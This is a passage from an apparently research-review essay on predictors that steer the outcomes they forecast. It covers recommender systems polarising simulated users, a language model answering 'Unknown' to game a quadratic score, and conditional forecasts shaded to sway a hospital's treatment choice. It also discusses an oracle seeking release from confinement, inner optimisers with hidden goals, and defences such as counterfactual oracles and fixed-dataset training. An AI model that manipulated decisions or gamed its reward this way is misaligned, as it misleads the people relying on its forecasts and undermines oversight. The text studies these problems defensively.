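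Context swapping separates a learner from the later benefits of its behaviour. Rotating predictors between hospitals would therefore help against a predictor that gives a poor forecast now to make later patients easier to predict. It would not remove the incentive to skew a forecast for surgery, because that benefit comes in the same round, when the hospital scores the predictor on the more predictable treatment.

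### Do recommender systems make people more predictable?

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender predicts which article a user will click and puts an article at the top of the page. Showing an article to a type of user always increases that type's interest in the topic. Users return more often if they like what they see and less often if they don't. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by learning what users want, changing what they want, or driving away users whose clicks it predicts badly.

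The researchers compared 20 recommenders trained separately with 20 trained under population-based training, which copied the most accurate ones. This selection made the recommenders more accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred rounds, one type of user usually made up almost the whole audience. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Less accurate ones changed their users less under selection than without it.

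The simulation shows that choosing recommenders by accuracy can speed up changes in people, but it assumes, and so can't show, that recommendations cause those changes. The result depended on the audience starting out evenly mixed and on users leaving or returning faster than their interests changed. Context swapping didn't help here because the audiences in the different copies grew apart. A recommender suited to one did not suit the next, so swapping mainly slowed learning.

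Other simulations reward recommenders for engagement instead of accuracy. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarize simulated users with its early suggestions. This made the users more predictable, so they clicked more reliably on later suggestions that matched their new views.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compared two simulated recommenders, one trained without restrictions and the other penalized for shifting users' preferences. It evaluated each one's recommendations against three sets of preferences.

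| Preferences used to value the recommendations | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had by that time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unrestricted recommender did best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, but its recommendations had almost no value when judged by users' initial preferences. These figures measure how much users' preferences changed, and users can change a great deal without becoming easier to predict.

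Evidence from real users is weaker. Krueger and colleagues summarize several field studies, all at least a decade old. A 2014 study by Nguyen and others found that a recommender offered its users a narrower range of items over time. Flaxman and Goel's 2015 study of 50,000 US internet users found that heavier users of social media and search engines saw more opposing views but were also further apart ideologically. A 2015 Facebook study found that the company's news feed algorithm affected the similarity of posts in a user's feed almost as much as the user's choice of friends did.

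None of these findings establishes that recommenders make people more predictable. A recommender that gradually learns a person's fixed tastes will also narrow its suggestions, without changing the person. To separate these explanations, a platform could randomly assign some users to a feed without recommendations. After some months, it could offer both groups the same neutral menu and check whether an outside model predicted choices less accurately for the users who had no recommendations. Even a clear difference wouldn't show whether training had favoured recommenders because they made people more predictable. Krueger and colleagues say that hidden incentives could contribute to polarization or false news, but don't claim that they are mainly responsible.

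### Language models trained on settled questions

Since early 2025, researchers have trained language models to forecast real events by rewarding them for accuracy. Nearly all of this work uses questions whose answers are already known. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) had a model write several forecasts for each of many settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, then trained it to prefer the forecasts closer to the outcome. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 14 billion parameters, and the reward was minus the squared error of its forecast.

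Because the events were already over, such training can't test steering, even if the models come to favour extreme forecasts, as some do. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the accuracy gain from training on outcomes at 5–10% but warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% after enough training. Memorizing the answers to training questions would cause this drift. So would rewarding a forecast for being closest to the outcome, because that reward isn't proper. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecast of 0% ends up closer to the outcome than an honest 30% in seven cases out of ten.

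Later studies have still used past events. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five proper scores by training a copy of the same model with each, on news questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days. In theory, the same forecast is best under all five scores, but the trained models differed. The model trained on the quadratic score was best at separating events that happened from those that didn't, while the one trained on the logarithmic score was best calibrated. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) is a practice environment that replays past events so that a model can forecast them date by date, without access to the outcomes or market prices.

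*AlphaBet* (2026) proves that a strictly proper reward still makes accurate forecasting optimal for a model that gathers information and forecasts the same event on several dates. The proof covers only events that the forecasts can't influence, so it would not apply to a forecast that a doctor acted on.

### Forecasting events that have yet to happen

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained models on live questions. Each day, their system collects about 2,000 candidate questions from 72 websites and keeps 500, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85 degrees Fahrenheit on a given date. At 8 p.m., the model searches the web at least once and gives a probability for each event. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes and uses them to train the model by reinforcement learning. Three open models improved in accuracy and calibration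 over successive rounds.

Reinforcement learning on live scores can reward steering only if the forecasts influence the outcomes, and in practice these forecasts don't. Nobody can change the weather in Dallas in response to a forecast, and the system stores the model's answers for scoring rather than giving them to someone who will act on them. The improvement is therefore good evidence that models can learn from delayed outcomes, but it is not evidence about steering.

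The same system could influence outcomes if it forecast share prices or a company's decisions and people started to follow its forecasts. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that one forecasting model trained on news questions has not yet been tested with real money. If a model or its readers traded on its forecasts, those trades could affect the prices it was trained to predict.

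*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) found that the way language models presented information changed people's decisions 27.58% of the time on average, and that the rate of harmful changes was 2.81%. Wording made a difference even when the facts were the same. A predictor could therefore steer a hospital's decisions without giving a false probability, for example by correctly reporting that surgery works 60% of the time while dwelling on the risks of anaesthesia. Accuracy scores don't measure wording, so checking every forecast against its outcome would not detect this. The experiment shows that the influence exists, but gives no evidence that the models were trying to use it.

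### Letting the model choose what it is scored on

Accuracy rewards have already caused a related problem in a language model that could choose its own target. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 open-ended questions, such as who will win an office. The model gives an answer and its confidence in it. When the reward included only the quadratic score for that confidence, the model tended to answer "Unknown" to hard questions. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced "Unknown" answers to about 4% of samples and improved accuracy.

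The researchers suggest that the quadratic score gives a model little incentive to explore when its confidence is low. The score also favours answering "Unknown". Suppose the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, and its reward is minus the squared error of its stated confidence. If it gives that guess with 30% confidence, its expected reward is −0.21. If it answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence, the answer is certain to be wrong, so its reward is 0, the highest possible. The useless answer has a more predictable result, just as the drug that nearly always fails has a more predictable result than surgery.

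If a correct answer earns an extra reward of 1, the total is the one-sided rule that Othman and Sandholm proposed for decisions. The honest guess then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09, compared with 0 for "Unknown". The researchers thus arrived by experiment at much the same remedy that the theory recommends, which is to give the predictor a stake in success. Although the model had no decision maker to mislead, the result shows a language model moving towards a predictable option under an accuracy reward, in ordinary reinforcement learning and without anyone passing a gradient through the choice.

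Systems that act can face the same incentive. *WMLLM* (2026) trains language models to solve optimization problems, requires them to predict the result of each proposed solution before trying it, and counts the prediction error in training. This should encourage a model to understand its problem, but it can also encourage proposals whose results are easy to predict. Suppose a bold design improves the result by 3 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and a minor change improves it by 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the model predicts these averages and the training signal is the improvement minus the squared prediction error, the bold design scores −1 on average and the minor change 0.99. The bold design scores higher only if the squared error has less than about half that weight. Testing whether the model's proposals become less varied as the weight increases could reveal such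 a bias.

### A direct test of shading

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether language models skew conditional forecasts to change a decision. Researchers could run such a test without real patients by inventing treatments, setting their true success rates, and giving the model enough case records to estimate them. A short program could then act as the hospital, giving each simulated patient the treatment with the better forecast and scoring only that forecast.

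The success rates should include some pairs for which shading improves the model's expected score, such as 50% and 25%, and others for which it doesn't, such as 90% and 80%. A model that underrated the better treatment in both kinds of pair would probably be pessimistic rather than shading for its score. The 50% and 25% pair also suits reinforcement learning, since ordinary errors will sometimes reverse the ranking of the two treatments.

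To measure shading, the researchers could present each case twice, once as a live decision and once as an old case whose treatment a coin toss had already determined. A model that doesn't shade its forecasts would give the same ones both times. If each forecast varies by about 10 points between attempts, about 63 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 5 points.

Three groups of models would be informative:

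- models trained only on old cases;
- models trained by reinforcement learning on live decisions, with the plain accuracy score;
- models trained in the same way with zero-sum scoring.

If only the models trained on live decisions with the plain score shaded their forecasts, that would confirm Hudson's small-network finding in language models, without a built-in gradient through the decision. Shading by models trained only on old cases would be more worrying, because it would mean they could exploit the score without ever having been rewarded for it. To test for this, the researchers would have to tell those models how the hospital chooses and scores, since a model without that information might report honestly only because it lacked it.

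Finding no shading would be harder to interpret, because the models might never have tried the shaded reports that would earn more reward. The researchers should therefore add some shaded reports to the training of a separate group and check that the reward reinforces them. They should also examine the models' explanations, since the probabilities could stay honest while the wording pushes the reader towards the easier-to-predict treatment.

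Hudson suggests a more dramatic demonstration, in which researchers would use population-based training to produce a predictor that steers, and human raters would then use its forecasts to judge another model's proposed actions. If the argument is right, the second model would learn to propose predictable actions instead of ones people want. Hudson also thinks developers could discourage steering by including decisions made by simple AI systems in a predictor's training, but warns that the predictor might learn to be honest only about those decisions. Researchers could test for this by training the predictor on simulated hospitals and then asking it to choose between investments.

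## Can training be set up so that steering is never rewarded?

Training rewards steering only if a forecast influences the outcome it is scored against and the training method credits the forecast for that influence. Developers can therefore keep an ordinary accuracy score and remove either the influence or the credit. One early proposal removes the influence by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads.

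### Scoring unread answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call their design a counterfactual oracle. As a worst case, they assume that at least one of the system's possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, and that it values release above everything else.

1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The predictor records an answer, which nobody sees yet.
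3. A random draw erases the answer with some small probability.
4. If the answer survives, the predictor gets a score of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer by a proper rule.

The predictor can earn a score only on rounds where its answer is erased and so can't affect the outcome. The usual proof that honesty is the best strategy therefore applies. On the other rounds it gets zero whatever people do, so it gains nothing by influencing them. The design also needs an automated scorer that the answer can't manipulate.

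A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. That suits the Covid forecaster, for whom no single forecast would have been accurate once announced. The oracle would forecast that a wave was certain, policy makers would impose distancing, and the wave wouldn't come. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want this kind of self-defeating forecast.

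For other questions, the answer can be far from what happens once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 with no forecast, the correct answer under the design is 6, but the company then earns 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on rounds where the forecast was erased and stayed well above zero on rounds where people read it.

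*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) makes this a general objection. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a situation other than the actual one.

### Actions that depend on the answer

The hospital's question is harder to ask because the hospital has no forecasts to act on in an erased round. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment will work gets a useful answer only if people try the treatment in erased rounds.

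Suppose the draw erases 1% of the answers, and on those rounds the hospital tosses a coin between surgery, which works 60% of the time, and the drug, which works 5% of the time. Under the quadratic rule, honest forecasts then score an average of 0.0071 per patient, while falsely forecasting a 4% success rate for surgery lowers the average to 0.0040. Lying can't raise the average score because the forecasts don't affect the coin toss. The hospital needs no inverse-probability weights, but 99 patients in 100 provide no training signal, and the coin tosses lead to about 3 fewer recoveries per thousand patients.

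The hospital would also find this promise easier to keep, because nobody knows which treatment looked worse on an erased round. The manager in a decision market must sometimes hire the developer with the worse forecast after seeing both. A company that will build only one power plant would still have to accept a small chance that a coin toss decides which one.

The hospital could instead let its doctors choose on erased rounds, but the forecasts would then describe the patients doctors pick without a forecast. In the earlier example of robust and frail patients, suppose that without a forecast the surgeon would operate only on robust patients. The correct forecast for surgery is then an 80% success rate, but a surgeon who sees that figure operates on everyone, and only 60% of the operations succeed.

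Some actions would happen only because of the forecast. If people would try a new treatment only after a favourable forecast, nobody tries it on erased rounds, and every forecast for it earns the same score. Training therefore doesn't reward the predictor for misleading people about that treatment, but it doesn't reward accuracy either.

People also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, which would bring back the influence the erasure was supposed to remove.

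*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but the quality of the answers depends on how well that model represents a world without those answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the predictor to a short list of safe answers, and people always read the one it gives. This blocks a long manipulative message, but a one-word answer is enough to send a patient to the drug. They admit that the design works worst on questions where giving an answer can make it come true. To choose between research projects, they suggest funding both the recommended project and a random one, and rewarding the predictor for how much better its choice does. The predictor then gets a higher reward when its chosen project succeeds, much as it does under the one-sided rule.

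### Cutting causal paths out of the objective

A causal influence diagram represents a system's decision, the things it affects and the system's score as points joined by arrows. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to work out what a system could have an incentive to observe or control. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves a test for systems that make one decision. Such a system can have an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that thing to its score.

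In the hospital example, the forecast affects the treatment, which affects the score. Training on old patient files removes the forecast's effect on the treatment. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the counterfactual oracle with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. Only the second copy affects the score, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real world.

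A causal path shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, zero-sum scoring keeps the path through the treatment, but two competing predictors that both report honestly each expect a score of zero whichever treatment the hospital gives.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove chosen causal paths from the training objective without changing the real world. They call parts of the world "delicate" if they are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. Their objective scores each action as if the delicate parts had developed as they would under some default behaviour.

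In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. Under the new objective, the agent is scored as if the person were still on the path, so pushing earns nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, so it can respond to a change in the delicate part without having any reason to cause one.

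For the hospital, the delicate part would be the choice of treatment. The developer could score forecasts as if doctors had followed their usual practice, giving treatment a with probability D(a). The expected score would be

Σ D(a) S(P(a), Q(a)).

D doesn't depend on the report, so the steering part of the gradient is zero. But if a patient had the drug, we can't observe how surgery would have gone. Farquhar and colleagues note that, except for effects within a single time step, experiments can't measure objectives of this kind, so developers would need a simulator or extra assumptions.

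Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where population-based training had sped up changes in users' interests. They selected recommenders by a score calculated as if users' interests had followed a default course. Interests then drifted less, accuracy fell only slightly, and training took less than 15% longer. Swapping recommenders between audiences reduced drift early on but increased it later, because swapping eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

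The drift continued, though, because people in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed them. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if its behaviour without that incentive is also harmless. They call this condition stability and consider it hard to prove. Armstrong and Gorman raised a related problem in 2021. A system with no incentive to influence something may still do so systematically because that thing is correlated with its reward. For example, the most interesting articles for a user might also be the ones that radicalise them. The hospital's process is also unstable, because a few unlucky early operations can end the use of surgery even when nothing rewards steering.

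### Training on a fixed dataset

Bengio and colleagues apply the ban on feedback to all of training. They set out requirements and a safety argument for a predictor that nobody has built yet. It would be trained to match a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with a broad prior over causal explanations of the world and updating it on a fixed dataset. The training loss is zero only if the predictor's answer to every question matches this posterior, including questions about treatments nobody will choose, which live scoring never tests.

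The dataset separates facts from claims. A measurement is recorded as a fact, but an assertion by the Flat Earth Society is recorded as "the Flat Earth Society stated this in 2025". The predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This should keep it from imitating the people it reads about and adopting their goals. For the same reason, developers would not start from an existing language model, so they would give up an easy way to make the predictor more capable.

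Their central rule is that the loss, the updates and the choice between checkpoints (saved versions of the model) may not favour a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of using its answers. Developers must choose between checkpoints by measures calculated from the fixed dataset. In the earlier example, one training setting left a forecast at 80% and another reached the fixed point of 60%. Under this rule, a developer couldn't prefer the first for its better live score.

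Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. If any reshuffling of possible futures leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike. In their example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the chance that it moves up equals the forecast, provided the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. A predictor could steer the number to 10 by forecasting 3/4 whenever it was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above. Swapping up and down would turn this into a predictor that steers the number to −10, so a predictor that the swap leaves unchanged can't steer it to either value.

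The swap permits steering towards predictable outcomes. A predictor that forecasts 3/4 above zero and 1/4 below zero passes the test and pushes the number away from zero. Its forecasts come true and earn 0.625 on average under the quadratic rule, compared with 0.5 for a forecast of 1/2. The symmetry wouldn't exclude a reward for live accuracy, because any predictor and its mirror image have the same live accuracy. The plain rule against using live results does exclude such a reward. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry leaves some targets unprotected, and they leave the exact relationship between the two versions of the rule to future work.

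### Forecasts as interventions

The predictor still has to forecast what its own answers will cause. Bengio and colleagues require it to treat an announced forecast as an intervention, a change made to the world from outside, rather than as evidence about the world. If an accurate predictor falsely announced that surgery works 4% of the time, a listener would take this as evidence that surgery is bad. A predictor that treated its own announcement as evidence could end up justifying almost any figure. When treated as an intervention, the announcement changes what the hospital will do but is not evidence of how well surgery works, so the forecast stays at 60%.

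The predictor can then answer a question such as "How likely is a bank run if the newspaper announces 90%?" for each possible announcement. An ordinary program around it, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, decides what to announce. It looks for a figure q that satisfies

q = Q(run, if the newspaper announces q),

where Q is the predictor's answer. In the bank example, this holds for 10%, 60% and 90%. The scaffold must choose between them by written criteria that people can audit, such as picking the figure with the lowest predicted chance of harm, which here is 10%. No training signal may flow back from the announcement to the predictor.

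If no figure satisfies the equation, the scaffold can announce the one that comes closest. For the Covid forecaster, that is the uninformative 50%.

The scaffold also uses the predictor as a guardrail, withholding an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a named harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answer. Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a rise in the chance of harm from 1% to 2% adds 0.70. This rule assumes that giving no answer is safe, which may not be true when a hospital needs to treat a patient urgently.

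### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training never reaches the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor along the way. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the named harm by more than a chosen limit, judged by the honest posterior. Their Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability that training has produced one at any given step:

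P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band of randomly initialised predictors with similar losses. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's dangerous share. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands, which is the probability of getting a dangerous predictor, is also at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million.

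The theorem is simple algebra, so the argument depends on R and C being small. For R, Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. For C, they argue that training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could concentrate on them only by accident.

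Bengio and colleagues assume independent errors only as an illustration, but the result depends heavily on that assumption. If one shared misconception caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%. A single false forecast for surgery could also harm thousands of similar patients, because the predictor keeps no memory between questions and gives the same answer whenever the hospital asks the same thing. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, so it does little to rule out ordinary steering between treatments. Protection against that steering comes from the training target and the ban on live results.

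The safety argument also assumes that the honest posterior is safe behind the guardrail, but many small risks could add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.05, and the increases accumulated, its probability would go from 1% to about 60%. Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors within a band. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several predictors.

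### Later data, customers and hidden goals

Developers will eventually train a new version of the predictor, and by then the available data will include the results of acting on the old version's forecasts. Bengio and colleagues reply that the new version can be trained on these results as ordinary observations in a new fixed dataset. The old version's training ended before the results existed, so it couldn't have rewarded that version for shaping them.

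Recording each announced forecast along with its result would help. In the earlier retraining example, the event happened 68% of the time after a forecast of 80%, and 63.2% of the time after a forecast of 68%. If the response is a straight line, these two results are enough to calculate the fixed point of 60%, which simple retraining only approaches. But the new dataset could still be one-sided. If the hospital stopped operating years ago, the posterior should remain uncertain about surgery, yet a hospital that compares only success probabilities may never operate again.

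The rule is also hard for developers to follow over time. Bengio and colleagues don't allow the results of deployment to influence the choice of future predictors. A company that drops a design because its forecasts did badly in use would break this rule, although most engineers would consider dropping it common sense.

The rule doesn't bind customers. If each of 20 suppliers had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous predictor, the chance that any of them did would be at most 20 in a million, so customers would rarely have one to choose. Ordinary errors are far more common, and in the earlier contest between 20 suppliers, they meant that choosing by live accuracy usually gave patients the worse treatment. Every supplier could follow Bengio and colleagues' rules without changing that result. If suppliers then copied the winner, the market would work like population-based training.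 A health authority could avoid this by comparing suppliers on old cases, where their forecasts didn't influence treatment.

Training might also produce an inner optimiser, a process inside the model that pursues a goal nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues reply that, whatever its goal, it would have to make a coordinated pattern of errors to get past the guardrail, and that such patterns are rare at every level of loss. The predictor also explains its answers in plain-language statements and assigns each one a probability, so a hidden plan should show up in the explanations or make the probabilities inconsistent. They concede that this is only a partial solution, because a model could hold beliefs that it never puts into words.

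Counting errors separately is also least convincing for an inner optimiser, because a single goal would coordinate all of its errors. How often training produces such goals is an open question, which the theorem handles by assuming that C is small. The fixed dataset protects against a model whose only goal is to lower its training loss, but not against one with some other goal.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests a test that developers could run on a finished predictor. They would tell it that people will try to do whatever it says, then ask which experiment those people will run next and what the result will be. They would then ask again after telling it that people will ignore its answer. If the predictor favoured simple experiments only in the first case, that would suggest steering.

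### Answering with a set

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between self-confirming forecasts to audited criteria, whereas Heitzig wants to remove the choice. In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. If the oracle announced 10%, 80% or 90%, that figure would become the startup's actual chance of success, although 80% is precarious. The oracle's choice among these figures would therefore determine how likely the startup is to succeed.

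Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities, C, that satisfies

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

where f(C′) is the chance of success after the oracle announces C′. Readers may narrow the set down and act as if the narrower set had been the answer, and the resulting chance will still be in C. Every figure in C is also the result of some such narrowing, so the set contains nothing superfluous. Several sets can meet this condition, but a theorem of Knaster and Tarski guarantees that there is a smallest one, and the oracle always reports that. A program can build it up from the empty set, which stands for giving no answer, by repeatedly adding the results of announcing each part of the set so far. Rounding the answers outwards to a fixed precision guarantees that the process ends.

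If the oracle must report an interval, the answer is often simple. Suppose the chance of the event rises smoothly with the forecast, and the reaction to an interval always falls between the lowest and highest reactions to the single figures in it. Then one end of the interval is the chance of the event with no announcement, and the other is the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from there. In the newspaper example, the oracle reports 10% to 30% if a bank run has a 30% chance when the newspaper publishes nothing, and 70% to 90% if that chance is 70%.

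The newspaper example also shows a drawback of this neutrality. When the chance of a run without a forecast is 70%, Bengio and colleagues' scaffold could announce 10%, which would prove accurate and prevent most of the runs. Heitzig's rule would announce 70% to 90%, and the chance of a run would then be at least 70%. The rule removes a way of influencing outcomes that a predictor might learn to exploit but that people might want to use. Heitzig offers a wider alternative that includes every self-confirming figure, but for the startup it gives 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be much use.

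Heitzig presents the method as a possible rule for the scaffold. The predictor would still learn to forecast the reaction to each possible announcement, and developers would grade it on accuracy alone, as long as no training signal passed back through the search for the set. The guardrail could also use a set. It would release an answer, withhold it or refer it to a person depending on the highest chance of harm in that set.

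The proposal does not prevent shading. If announcements don't affect how well surgery works, the set contains only 60%, and a predictor with a reason to report 4% would still have that reason. Heitzig also leaves open how to learn the reactions to announcements that are never made, since only the actual announcement has an observable outcome.
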